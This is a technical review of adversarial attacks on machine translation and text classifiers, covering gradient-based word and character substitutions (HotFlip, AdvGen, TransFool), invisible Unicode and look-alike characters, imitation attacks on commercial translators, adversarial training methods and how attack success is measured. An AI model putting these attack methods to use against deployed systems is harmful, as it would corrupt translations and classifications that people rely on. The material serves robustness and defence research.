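The technique started with characters, when Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, tried to make a news classifier mislabel articles by changing a few letters. In one example, turning "mood" into "mooP" changed the classifier's label for an article about Soweto from "World" to "Sci/Tech". The researchers ran the classifier forwards and backwards once and used the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible change, because running it on each change would have been slow.

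The estimate works the same way for whole words. Let $w_i$ be the embedding of the word at position $i$, $g_i$ the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding, and $\hat{w}$ the embedding of a candidate replacement. The replacement moves the embedding by $\hat{w} - w_i$, so the straight-line approximation predicts that the loss will rise by

$$(\hat{w} - w_i) \cdot g_i$$

The score for a replacement is the product $a \cdot r$ from the work on embedding noise, except that $r$ must now end exactly at another word's embedding. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* uses this score for translation and picks the position and word that maximize it. One matrix multiplication computes the scores for every position and word, which takes no more computation than the model already uses to score its output words.

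HotFlip's formula gives the same number in a different form. It represents a word $a$ as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the entry for $a$ and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the word's embedding, so by the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to the entry for any word $b$ is $e_b \cdot g_i$, where $e_b$ is the embedding of $b$. HotFlip's score for replacing $a$ with $b$ is the difference between two such derivatives, $e_b \cdot g_i - e_a \cdot g_i$.

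Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, tested the estimate by changing one character in every word of a German test set and comparing the predicted rise in loss with the true one. The rank correlation was 0.61, so the estimate is useful for ranking changes by harm but poor at predicting how much harm each one does. The AdvGen paper reports no such test for whole words.

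Each score also assumes that the rest of the sentence stays the same. A careful attacker makes one change, recomputes the gradient and repeats, perhaps following several promising sequences of changes in parallel (a beam search). This is too slow for training, so Ebrahimi and colleagues made all the changes at once from a single gradient, and training took about three times as long as usual.

### Dot product and cosine

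AdvGen replaces the dot product with the cosine of the angle between the step $\hat{w} - w_i$ and the gradient $g_i$. The two scores can disagree. Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers, the original word is at $w = (1, 0)$ and the gradient is $g = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1:

| Candidate | Step from $w$ | Length of step | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.999 |
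| (3, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) | 2.06 | 1.6 | 0.776 |

Ranking by cosine selects the first candidate, which lies almost exactly in the harmful direction, while ranking by dot product selects the second, which is less closely aligned with it but much farther away. The dot product is the cosine multiplied by the lengths of the step and the gradient, so it favours distant words. If the loss were linear, the second word would do more harm. But the linear approximation is least reliable far from the starting point, and a distant word is also more likely to have a different meaning.

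The cosine doesn't depend on distance, so it doesn't favour nearby words either. A candidate at (7, 8) would be ten units away but would score higher than both words in the table, with a cosine of exactly 1. Keeping replacements close therefore requires a separate rule. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* tests one that allows only the ten nearest words in embedding space. This limit also makes the straight-line estimate more reliable.

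The gradient is longer for words on which the translation depends heavily. The dot product reflects this when it compares positions, but the cosine does not, because it divides by the gradient's length. This does not harm AdvGen, which picks positions at random and uses the score only to choose between words at the same position.

### Training on random and on chosen edits

Before AdvGen, Ebrahimi and colleagues had compared random and gradient-chosen changes for a translation model that reads characters. The edits flipped, inserted, deleted or swapped characters. They accepted an edit only if the result was not a real word, to avoid cases like German *nacht* ("night") turning into *nackt* ("naked"), where the translation ought to change. The BLEU scores for French to English were:

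| Training | Clean text | Random edits | Gradient-chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.54 | 6.85 | 5.36 |
| With random edits | 34.48 | 32.62 | 13.60 |
| With gradient-chosen edits | 37.15 | 32.72 | 31.94 |

The model trained on gradient-chosen edits did as well on random edits as the model trained on random edits, and it scored much higher on gradient-chosen edits. It also kept nearly all of its quality on clean text.

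The gap between 13.60 and 31.94 overstates the difference between the two models. For each model trained on random noise, Ebrahimi and colleagues started the gradient-based attack from a test set that already contained that noise. The model trained on random edits therefore faced two rounds of edits, while the other model faced only one. They consider this the fairer comparison, but it doesn't show how the first model would have done against gradient-chosen edits alone.

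The attack in this test was also the same quick search used in training. HotFlip tested its news classifier against a stronger attack, a slower beam search. Training on quickly chosen character flips gave the best protection, but the beam search still succeeded 69% of the time, down from 98%. Its success rate was 87% after training with worst-case noise in the character embeddings and 96% after training on random flips.

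Ebrahimi and colleagues also changed the loss to search for edits that would remove a particular word from the translation or replace it with another. Garbling the German word for "psychotherapist" in this way made a model write "psychopath". To remove a word from a French-to-English translation, the gradient-based search needed 1.9 character changes on average, compared with 7.7 for random edits. When the goal was only to make the translation worse, random edits to every word did nearly as much damage to an ordinary model as edits chosen by gradient.

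A model trained to resist gradient-chosen word replacements does not necessarily resist gradient-chosen typos. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, such typos lowered an ordinary model's chrF, a score like BLEU but computed on sequences of characters, by 24 to 25%. For a model trained on an equal mix of clean sentences and sentences with unrestricted word replacements, the drop was 25 to 27%. Training on the typos reduced it to between 16 and 20%.

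### AdvGen: one attack on the source, one on the decoder's input

For each sentence pair, AdvGen creates an altered source sentence and then an altered input for the decoder. With the settings that Cheng and colleagues used for Chinese to English, it works as follows:

1. Pick a quarter of the source positions at random.
2. At each of them, take the ten words that a language model considers most probable, given the words on both sides.
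3. Replace the original word with the candidate that has the highest cosine score. The result is $x'$.
4. Run the translation model on $x'$, compute a new gradient with respect to the words that the decoder receives, and replace half of those in a similar way. The result is $z'$.
5. Train the model to produce the original reference $y$ from $x'$ and $z'$.

The method chooses all the replacements in a sentence at once, using one gradient. The full training loss adds this term to the ordinary translation loss and to the losses of two language models, one for each language, which share their embeddings with the translation model. Training starts from scratch, whereas AST starts from an already trained model. Generating the replacements adds at most 20% to the training time.

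Ordinary training never exposes the decoder to its own mistakes, and step 4 compensates for this. If the reference is "the plane landed safely", AdvGen may give the decoder "the train landed" and still train it to predict "safely", so that it learns to continue correctly after a mistake. AdvGen chooses the decoder's candidate words by giving equal weight to a language model and the translation model's own predictions, so the wrong words tend to be ones the translation model might produce.

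The positions for these changes come from the attention scores, which indicate how strongly each target word is linked to each source word. Let $M_{ij}$ be the score for source word $i$ and target word $j$, and let $\delta_i$ be 1 if AdvGen has changed source word $i$ and 0 if it has not. The probability of choosing target position $j$ is

$$P(j) = \frac{\sum_i M_{ij}\,\delta_i}{\sum_k \sum_i M_{ik}\,\delta_i}$$

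Suppose two source words have changed, and their scores for three target words are (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6). The sums are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, so the three positions have probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%. The decoder therefore gets most of its wrong words where the altered source is most likely to cause errors.

The 2019 definition of an adversarial example requires $R(x', x) \le \epsilon$, but AdvGen never calculates $R$. Instead, it limits the share of words that may change and picks replacements from a list of ten candidates. Cheng and colleagues expect the language model to preserve similarity of meaning, but it measures whether a word fits the context, and both "good" and "bad" fit after "the film was". In *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022) later objected that replacements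 can even reverse the meaning, which makes the original reference translation wrong.

A stricter rule for replacing words would have left few adversarial examples to train on. When Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted HotFlip to whole words in film reviews, they required the original word and its replacement to have the same part of speech and embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also excluded common function words. With one or two replacements per review, they fooled the classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

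AdvGen's short list also limits how closely a replacement can follow the gradient. In 512 dimensions, a step in a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with the gradient, positive or negative, and the best of ten such steps would have about 0.07. Worst-case embedding noise has a cosine of 1. Real words do not lie in random directions, and the paper does not report the cosines, but this rough calculation suggests that AdvGen's replacements are only somewhat more harmful than random picks from the same list. Cheng and colleagues did not try random picks, so their experiments can't separate the effect of the gradient from that of the language model.

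### AST and AdvGen on the same transformer

To compare AdvGen with earlier methods, Cheng and colleagues reimplemented several of them on one transformer and trained it on 1.2 million Chinese-English sentence pairs. NIST 2006 was again the validation set. The averages in the last column are calculated from their scores on the other five sets:

| Training method | NIST 2006 | Average of five test sets |
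|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.59 | 42.75 |
| Word dropout | 44.96 | 43.57 |
| Worst-case noise in source embeddings | 45.11 | 43.56 |
| Feature-level AST | 45.37 | 43.61 |
| SwitchOut | 45.47 | 43.87 |
| Word-level AST | 45.78 | 43.95 |
| AdvGen | 46.95 | 44.98 |

AST helped the transformer less than it had helped the recurrent model, and word-level noise now worked better than feature-level noise. The transformer without added noise scored 44.59, slightly more than the 44.44 that Cheng and colleagues had reached in 2018 with their best recurrent AST model. Tuning may partly explain AST's smaller gains. Cheng and colleagues searched for the best AdvGen settings on this validation set, but do not mention doing so for AST on the transformer.

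On the test sets, AdvGen beat word-level AST by about one point and ordinary training by 2.23 points. The paper's average gain of 2.25 includes the validation set. For English to German, AdvGen scored 28.34 with the standard transformer and 30.01 with the larger one, compared with 27.30 and 28.40 in the 2017 transformer paper.

Adding 1.2 million back-translated English sentences to the training data gave an average score of 44.87, about the same as AdvGen achieved without extra text. Using both raised the average to 46.55, so the two methods seem to improve different things.

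### Noisy input

For the noise test, Cheng and colleagues replaced 5, 10 or 15% of the words in NIST 2006 with words that had similar embeddings. They made 100 noisy versions of each sentence and kept the one that a language model rated most natural. At 15%, the results were as follows. The last column is BLEU between each model's translations of the noisy and clean sentences:

| Training method | Clean BLEU | BLEU with 15% noise | Share lost | Agreement with own clean output |
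|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.59 | 35.71 | 20% | 52.50 |
| Worst-case noise in source embeddings | 45.11 | 36.44 | 19% | 53.51 |
| Word-level AST | 45.78 | 38.46 | 16% | 56.11 |
| AdvGen | 46.95 | 39.89 | 15% | 60.70 |

Both AST and AdvGen made the transformer more resistant to this noise, but AdvGen was hardly more resistant than AST. AdvGen scored higher than AST by 1.17 BLEU points on clean text, 1.30 and 1.13 at the two lower noise levels, and 1.43 at the highest, so most of its lead comes from better translation in general.

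AdvGen's advantage over AST is clearer in the agreement scores, where it led by 4.6 points at the highest noise level. Its translations changed less, but the changes it avoided had little effect on the match with the reference, and some may have been harmless rewordings. In Cheng and colleagues' example, replacing "close" with a synonym in a sentence about China and Russia made the ordinary transformer drop both countries' names. The AdvGen model kept them but changed "reflects" to "embodied", although the corresponding source word had stayed the same.

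The test noise also resembles the training noise. AST and AdvGen both train on replaced words, and the test uses a language model to select the most natural noisy sentence, which is similar to AdvGen's filter. The test does not include swaps, deletions or typos.

AdvGen trains on gradient-chosen replacements, but Cheng and colleagues did not run any gradient-based attack on the finished model. Choosing the most natural of 100 random versions probably makes the noise milder, if anything. The direct evidence that training on deliberately harmful changes protects a translation model against them comes from Ebrahimi and colleagues' work on characters, with the reservations above. Attackers who lack a commercial system's parameters can train an imitation on its output and use the imitation to compute harmful changes. This method worked against Google's translator in April 2020, according to *Imitation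 Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020).

### The decoder's share of the gain

An ablation on the clean NIST 2006 set shows where AdvGen's improvement came from:

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.59 |
| With the language-model losses | 45.08 |
| With language-model losses and source replacements | 45.23 |
| With language-model losses and target replacements | 46.26 |
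| With source and target replacements only | 46.61 |
| Everything | 46.95 |

Adversarial source replacements alone barely raised BLEU, from 45.08 to 45.23. Target replacements alone, made in the decoder's input, raised it to 46.26. Source replacements helped more when combined with target replacements, adding a further 0.69 points. Cheng and colleagues report that removing the target replacements loses 1.87 points, but that is the loss from removing both kinds. Removing only the target replacements loses 1.72 points.

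Replacing more of the source words lowered the score. With no changes on the target side, replacing 50% of the source words gave 44.25 and replacing 75% gave 44.18, both below the 45.08 of the model trained without replacements. With so many words replaced, the reference is often no longer a translation of the source. The replacement rate made little difference on the target side, where replacing 25, 50 or 75% of the words with the source unchanged gave between 46.14 and 46.26. The decoder can always use the intact source when its own earlier words are unreliable. Learning to do so more often may be the main benefit of target-side replacement, although the experiments do not test this directly.

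This pattern does not hold everywhere. Takase and Kiyono did not test AdvGen, but they compared the two sides in English-German experiments with random replacements. With a large transformer, replacing only source words raised average BLEU from 26.88 to 27.27, replacing only target words left it at 26.89, and replacing both raised it to 27.57. With a smaller transformer, no choice of side changed the score by more than about 0.2 points. They replaced at most a tenth of the words, while AdvGen replaced half on the target side. The disagreement may come from this difference in the amount of noise, or from the language, the data or the way of choosing words.

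AdvGen's ablation, like AST's, covers only clean text, so the attacks on the source might still account for the model's resistance to noisy input.

### AdvAug: mixing two altered sentences

In *AdvAug*, the same group (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describe AdvGen's sentences as unnatural and not ideal for training. They took a Chinese sentence saying that a plane, miraculously, did not hit any homes or a hospital, and replaced *huo* ("or") with *ji* ("and"). An ordinary transformer then lost the "not" and wrote that the plane had landed at home and hospital.

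AdvAug uses AdvGen to make two altered versions of the same sentence, $x'$ and $x''$, and then blends their embeddings position by position:

$$e(\tilde{x}_i) = \lambda\, e(x'_i) + (1 - \lambda)\, e(x''_i)$$

It does the same with the two altered decoder inputs. The weight $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn from a Beta distribution whose shape depends on a setting $\alpha$. The best value was $\alpha = 8$, which keeps $\lambda$ mostly between about 0.4 and 0.6, so the result is close to a plain average. The idea adapts mixup, which trains image classifiers on blends of two pictures.

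Blending makes the noise more widespread but milder. If each version has a quarter of its source words replaced, and the positions are chosen independently, then 56% of positions keep the original word in both versions. Another 38% keep it in only one, so the blended embedding lies about halfway between the original word and a replacement. The original word is missing from both versions at only 6% of positions, compared with 25% in an AdvGen sentence. The model can therefore still detect most of the original words, which makes the original reference a fairer target.

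Cheng and colleagues instead justify the blend by arguing that a point between two adversarial examples is still within the allowed distance of the original. That is true of a ball in embedding space, but AdvGen limits the share of changed words and picks replacements from a list of candidates, so it allows only a set of separate sentences, with no points between them. AdvAug thus moves from word-level noise back to feature-level noise, with real words determining the direction and size of that noise.

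Besides blending sentences, the method trains the model to match its own predictions for the clean sentence, as in VAT, instead of the reference. Cheng and colleagues say this worked better than using the reference, but they give no figures. The loss on blended sentences also gradually leaves out the easiest examples. Under their formula for Chinese to English, it would skip about a quarter of the blended sentences after 100,000 steps.

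AdvAug adds a second kind of blend, which mixes two unrelated sentence pairs and trains the model on the same mixture of its predictions for each. The contributions on Chinese to English, with averages again calculated from the separate scores, were:

| Training | NIST 2006 | Average of five test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.57 | 43.26 |
| AdvGen | 46.95 | 44.98 |
| Clean text and blends of unrelated sentences | 46.73 | 44.91 |
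| Clean text and blends of altered sentences | 47.89 | 46.73 |
| All of these (AdvAug) | 49.26 | 47.07 |

Blending altered sentences was the most valuable part. When Cheng and colleagues trained on two altered versions of each sentence without blending them, they saw no gain over AdvGen. The second kind of blend added 1.37 points on the validation set but only 0.34 on the test sets. On its own, it did almost as well as AdvGen, although it doesn't replace words or search for harmful ones. A gain on clean text as large as AdvGen's is therefore no evidence that a model needs adversarial examples.

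The method also worked for other languages. On two English-French test sets, AdvAug scored 43.03 and 40.91, compared with 41.76 and 39.46 for AdvGen and 40.78 and 37.57 for ordinary training. For English to German, it scored 29.57, compared with 28.34 for AdvGen and 27.30 for ordinary training. Some of the improvement comes from less overfitting. The ordinary Chinese-English model reached its best validation score after about 20,000 steps and then got worse, while the AdvAug model showed no significant decline even after 100,000. Training with AdvAug takes about 3.3 times as long as usual.

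Cheng and colleagues repeated the noise test and included Sato and colleagues' worst-case embedding noise:

| Training method | Clean BLEU | 5% noise | 15% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.59 | 41.54 (7% lost) | 35.71 (20% lost) |
| Worst-case noise in both embeddings | 45.75 | 44.04 (4% lost) | 38.78 (15% lost) |
| AdvGen | 46.95 | 44.20 (6% lost) | 39.89 (15% lost) |
| AdvAug | 49.26 | 47.53 (4% lost) | 41.76 (15% lost) |

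AdvAug had the highest score at every noise level, but at 15% noise, AdvAug, AdvGen and the model trained with embedding noise all lost the same share of their scores. The embedding-noise model was trained without any word replacements. Such noise did not help at all in Takase and Kiyono's test, where replacements came from the whole vocabulary. Here the replacements had embeddings similar to those of the original words, which makes them closer to the small shifts used in training.

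The differences at 5% are harder to interpret. The scores for ordinary training and AdvGen are identical to those published in 2019, while the other two are new. Cheng and colleagues write that they constructed the noisy test set in the same way as before, which may mean that they generated a new one. If so, the old and new scores come from different noisy sentences, and the new scores could be higher partly because the noise was easier.

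## How the distance between two sentences is measured, 2019 to 2026

Embedding noise seemed to help only against replacements that were close to the original words in embedding space. Researchers have measured the distance between two sentences in many other ways. Each measure allows different changes, and under some of them a change that alters the meaning can count as smaller than replacing a word with a synonym.

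### Five small edits

Take the sentence "he said the film was good" and alter it in five ways:

| Edit | Words changed | Character edits | chrF | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "film" becomes "movie" | 1 | 5 | 62.5 | Yes |
| "film" becomes "flim" | 1 | 2 | 74.7 | Yes, with a typo |
| An invisible character inside "film" | 1 | 1 | 83.7 | Yes |
| "not" before "good" | 1 | 3 | 82.9 | No |
| "he" becomes "she" | 1 | 1 | 98.9 | No |

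Each edit changes one word, so they all count equally under a limit on the number of changed words, like the one in word-level AST. The next column gives the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed for each edit, ignoring spaces. By this count, "she" is very close to "he" and "movie" is the farthest from its original.

The chrF scores, calculated here from the standard formula, are no better as a guide to meaning. chrF compares sequences of one to six characters, again ignoring spaces. Let $P$ be the share of sequences in the altered sentence that also occur in the original, and $R$ the share of the original's sequences that survive in the altered one, each averaged over the six lengths. The usual version gives more weight to $R$:

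$$\text{chrF} = 100 \times \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

Swapping two letters in "film" keeps all 20 letters of the sentence, 16 of its 19 pairs and 8 of its 15 six-letter sequences. Over all six lengths, $P$ and $R$ both average 0.747. Changing "he" to "she" at the start of the sentence keeps every original sequence and adds only a few new ones, so the score is 98.9. In the middle of a sentence, the extra letter would break up some sequences and lower the score more.

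Embedding-based measures sort the edits differently. A small ball around each word's embedding usually contains no other word, so a tight bound on vector length rules out all five edits. Adding "not" also adds an embedding, so one sentence's embeddings can't simply be subtracted from the other's. A list of nearest neighbours would probably allow replacing "film" with "movie", but also "he" with "she", just as "bad" was close to "good" in the film-review classifier.

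AdvGen shortlists its replacements with a language model, which would reject "flim" but accept "movie", "not" and "she", since all three make fluent sentences. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) shows that fluency can be a very poor proxy for meaning. Its attack on text classifiers chose replacements with a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words around it. Human judges found that 7% of the altered texts they examined kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. According to the paper, the language model probably caused many of the changes in meaning, since it sometimes proposed antonyms, and the attack's deletion of words probably produced much of the nonsense. The texts were also a hard sample, because 96% of them came from attacks on a classifier trained to resist such attacks.

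A sentence encoder turns each sentence into a single vector, and the similarity score is the cosine between two vectors. This method can treat "film" and "movie" as nearly equivalent, and the sentences can differ in length. But one wrong name or pronoun in a long sentence may barely change the vector. Most recent attacks on translation use a measure of this kind.

### Changes that a reader cannot see

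The invisible character in the table is a zero-width space, one of several Unicode characters that take up no room on the screen. *Fall of Giants* (2021) identifies 24 characters that an attacker could insert invisibly into a sentence. According to *Invisible Threats* (2023), such characters made Google Translate produce wrong results.

In "Bad Characters", Boucher and colleagues extended the idea. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) describes their attack as also using look-alike letters from other alphabets, and control characters that delete text or change its direction. These characters are missing from the model's vocabulary, so splitting words into pieces produces an unknown symbol or the wrong pieces. A search algorithm uses only the model's output to find places where these characters do damage. The bound $\epsilon$ limits the number of changes.

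Inserting an invisible character is the closest text equivalent to changing an image's pixels by less than the eye can detect. The reader sees the same sentence, so the old reference is still a correct translation. A measure of text similarity can miss this completely. chrF gives the sentence with the invisible character a score of 83.7, about the same as when "not" is added.

Look-alike letters are a less clear case. *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) notes that their resemblance depends heavily on the font, so the same edit may be invisible in one program and noticeable in another. Unlike synonyms and typos, both kinds are easy for software to detect. Removing or converting unusual characters before translation would deal with many of them without any special training for the model.

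### Meaning kept in the source and lost in the translation

Researchers judged most early attacks on translation models only by how much the attacks damaged the output. Paul Michel and three colleagues objected to this in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. If an attacker changes "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly", the translation ought to change too. They proposed that an adversarial example should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the translation.

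To apply this rule, one needs a similarity score $s$ between 0 and 1. Let $x$ be the original source and $x'$ the altered one, $y$ the reference, and $y_M$ and $y'_M$ the model's translations of $x$ and $x'$. The damage to the translation is the relative drop, which is the share of the score lost, as in the earlier noise tests, but never less than 0:

$$d = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s(y, y_M) - s(y, y'_M)}{s(y, y_M)}\right)$$

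A fall from 0.60 to 0.45 and a fall from 0.40 to 0.30 both give $d = 0.25$, which makes it possible to compare easy and difficult language pairs. The success of the attack is

$$S = s(x, x') + d$$

$S$ is above 1 exactly when $d$ exceeds $1 - s(x, x')$, meaning the translation lost more than the source did. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting source similarity and $d$ separately and using $S$ only where a single number is needed. They leave the choice of $s$ open, but consider human judgement ideal and use chrF as a substitute in most of their experiments.

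One of their successful examples is a French sentence about people reinvesting money in more lawsuits. Swapping and repeating letters in three words left the source chrF at 80.89 but reduced the whole translation to "de plus." The translation's chrF dropped by 84.06%, so $S$ was 1.65. In an unsuccessful example, the model translated a misspelled French version of "it was in July 1969" as "This is. in 1969." The source chrF was 54.46 and the drop was 0, so $S$ was only 0.54. The translation lost the month, but its chrF did not fall because the reference begins with "This is", while the model's original translation began with "This was".

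### Any word, a neighbour or a typo

Michel and colleagues compared three attacks. All of them replaced three words per sentence and used the gradient to choose the replacements, as HotFlip does. They differed in which replacements they allowed:

- The unconstrained attack could use any word in the vocabulary.
- The neighbour attack could use only the ten words with the closest embeddings.
- The character-swap attack exchanged two adjacent letters inside a word so that the result was not in the vocabulary. If the word was too short or no swap worked, it repeated the last letter.

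In the French question *Pourquoi faire cela ?* ("Why do this?"), the unconstrained attack replaced *Pourquoi* with the word for "building", and the neighbour attack replaced it with the word for "interrogate". Either replacement preserves little of the meaning. The character swap produced *Puorquoi*, which a French reader would understand at once.

The attacks tried to raise a slightly different loss from the one used in training:

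$$\sum_{n} \log\big(1 - P(y_n \mid y_{<n}, x')\big)$$

This rises fastest when the model's probability for a nearly certain word starts to fall. Under the ordinary loss, $-\log P$, an attack gains most by making an already unlikely word even less likely, which may not change the output.

On a transformer with a vocabulary of whole words, the results for French to English were:

| Allowed replacements | Source chrF | Drop in translation chrF | $S$ |
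|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 73.23 | 24.68% | 0.98 |
| Ten nearest neighbours | 77.88 | 18.59% | 0.96 |
| Character swaps | 87.02 | 21.75% | 1.09 |

The unconstrained attack damaged the translation most, but it damaged the source even more. Limiting the choice to neighbours kept the source closer to the original but weakened the attack by about the same amount. Only character swaps passed the threshold of 1.

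The same pattern held across three source languages, two architectures, and vocabularies of whole words or word pieces. In these twelve settings, $S$ ranged from 1.03 to 1.10 for character swaps. For the other two attacks, $S$ exceeded 1 only once, by less than 0.01.

Character swaps succeed partly because of the whole-word vocabulary. A model with this vocabulary converts every unknown word to the same placeholder, so it can't learn from the resemblance between *Puorquoi* and *Pourquoi*. When the French-English transformer used word pieces, the drop under character swaps was smaller, at 17.85%, and $S$ was 1.06.

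### Does chrF favour typos?

One objection to this ranking is that chrF compares characters, so an attack that keeps most of a word's characters will score higher. In the film example, a typo also scores higher than a synonym.

Michel and colleagues tested chrF against human judgement. French speakers rated 900 pairs of original and altered sentences, 300 from each attack, with one, two or three words replaced. The scale ran from 0, for sentences with completely different meanings or a sentence without any meaning, to 5, for two well-formed sentences with essentially the same meaning. Two people rated each pair, and a third decided if they disagreed. English speakers rated 1,200 pairs of references and translations in the same way. The correlations with the ratings were:

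| Measure | French source | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.415 | 0.357 |
| METEOR | 0.440 | 0.478 |
| chrF | 0.586 | 0.497 |

METEOR matches words and gives credit for synonyms and different forms of the same word. In English, it did nearly as well as chrF, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers concede that chrF gives character swaps an advantage over the neighbour attack in Czech and German, where METEOR rates the neighbour attack's sentences as more similar to the originals, but not in French, where METEOR also favours the swaps. They add that even among sentences altered by the neighbour attack, chrF agreed best with the human ratings, with a correlation of 0.606, compared with 0.584 for METEOR and 0.534 for BLEU.

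The reply is reasonable but doesn't fully answer the objection. The objection concerns the comparison between kinds of attack, whereas correlations within one kind show whether chrF can rank those sentences. The average human rating for each attack would address the objection directly, but the paper does not give it. chrF also did worst on the character swaps, where its correlation with the ratings was only 0.383. Overall, a correlation of 0.586 means that chrF accounts for about a third of the variation in the French ratings, which makes it useful for comparing averages over thousands of sentences but a poor guide to any single sentence.

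The paper also reports that 90% of the French pairs rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 78. This does not mean that a pair with a chrF above 78 probably keeps its meaning, because two sentences that differ only in "he" and "she" would easily score above 78.

### A correct translation that counts as a failure

When $S$ relies on chrF, a correct translation can count as a successful attack, as the film example shows. Suppose a perfect model translates "he said the film was good" into French as *il a dit que le film était bon*, exactly like the reference. When "he" is changed to "she", the model correctly writes *elle* instead of *il*, but its chrF against the old reference drops by 11%. The source similarity is 0.99, so $S$ is 1.10 and the attack counts as a success.

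Adding "not" leads to the same result. The correct translation now contains *n'était pas bon*, its chrF is 27% lower, and the source similarity is 0.83. $S$ is again 1.10, about the same as the average for character swaps. A model that ignored the new words and repeated its old translation would be wrong, but $d$ would be 0 and the attack would count as a failure.

AdvGen's opening example has the same problem, since it also changes "he" to "she". The rule Michel and colleagues propose would exclude such examples, but their automatic version accepts them because chrF can't detect the change. In his 2021 thesis, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, Michel still says it is unclear how to efficiently measure whether two sentences have similar meanings.

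### What the choice does to training

A poor measure can also harm a model that trains on the altered sentences. Michel and colleagues trained recurrent translation models on clean and altered sentences with the old references, as AST does with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{true}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{noisy}}$. They gave the altered sentences a weight of $\alpha$ and the clean ones $1 - \alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, the model trains on altered sentences only. The results for French to English were:

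| Training input | chrF on clean text | Drop under character swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Clean sentences | 55.67 | 23.60% |
| Unconstrained replacements only | 53.39 | 25.67% |
| Character swaps only | 55.60 | 15.72% |

Unconstrained replacements made the model worse on clean text and gave it no protection against typos. Character swaps reduced the damage from typos by a third and barely affected performance on clean text, even though the model never trained on a clean sentence. This is probably because the original reference translation still fits a source with *Puorquoi*, but not one in which "building" has replaced "Why".

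A poor choice of $x'$ does much less harm when clean sentences are mixed in. With $\alpha = 0.5$, unconstrained replacements lowered clean chrF only to 55.55, and character swaps raised it to 55.88. AST uses the same equal mix.

The researchers did not test whether character-swap training also protects against replaced words, so their results don't show whether preserving meaning helps in general or whether the training worked best against the kind of change it used.

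### TransFool and the embeddings of a language model

The neighbour attack failed partly because a translation model's embeddings are a poor guide to meaning. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *TransFool*, took their embeddings from a language model instead. Their attack looks for an altered sentence that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Adv}} + 20\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Sim}} + 1.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$$

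$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Adv}}$ is low when the old reference becomes unlikely, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is low when the sentence is fluent. The distance from the original is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Sim}} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(1 - \cos(v_i, v'_i)\big)$$

where $v_i$ and $v'_i$ are the language model's embeddings of the $i$-th word piece in the original and altered sentences, and $k$ is the number of pieces. Unchanged pieces contribute nothing. In a sentence of 27 pieces, one replacement with a cosine of 0.5 adds only 0.019 to the average, whether it replaces a minor adjective or the subject of the sentence.

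TransFool moves all the embeddings a short way in the direction that lowers the total loss, then replaces each with the closest real word piece. Most return to their original piece, but a few change. The attack repeats this until the translation's BLEU falls to 40% of its original value or 500 steps have passed. Increasing the weight of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Sim}}$ keeps the sentences closer to the originals but fools the model less often.

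Sadrizadeh and colleagues attacked the English-to-French MarianMT model and checked the results with a separate sentence encoder. They counted an attack as successful if it at least halved the BLEU score:

| Attack | Successful | Similarity, all sentences | Similarity, successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFool | 69% | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Neighbours | 37% | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Seq2Sick | 27% | 0.75 | 0.56 |

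Seq2Sick is an older attack that also searches in the translation model's own embedding space. The last column matters most because an attack that fails often may leave many sentences nearly unchanged, which raises its average similarity without showing how similar the sentences that fooled the model are to the originals.

When TransFool switched to the translation model's embeddings, its attacks succeeded about as often, but similarity fell to 0.78. With these embeddings, it rewrote a sentence about drivers in Oregon to include "Disk drivers" and "editions Licensee".

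For 90 sentences, Sadrizadeh and colleagues also asked two volunteers to rate each result from 0 to 100, and kept only the results whose two ratings were less than 30 points apart. TransFool's sentences scored 67.8 for similarity to the original and 66.4 for fluency, both higher than the other attacks' scores. Under the raters' instructions, a similarity of 67.8 means that the two sentences are roughly equivalent but may differ in some details.

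In the paper's examples, TransFool replaced "Oregon" with "Quebec", "Ms." with "Mr." and, in a description of a system, "outdated" with "clearer". It also changed a room number and a fax number in the "Mr." example. A translator has to get these details right, and in each case the reference translation of the original sentence is wrong for the new one.

Some of the damage is still real. After the change to "Quebec", the model correctly wrote *Québec* but left out "The most eager is". To separate such errors from correct changes, Sadrizadeh and colleagues translated the French output back into English and compared it with the sentence the model had been given. On BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity, the score was 0.81 for original sentences and 0.73 for altered ones, so the attack did make the translations worse. The score against the old references fell much further, from 0.73 to 0.32,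 in a version of the attack that aimed to lower BLEURT. The two tests are not directly comparable, and translating back can hide errors, but the gap suggests that much of the apparent damage was the model correctly translating a changed source.

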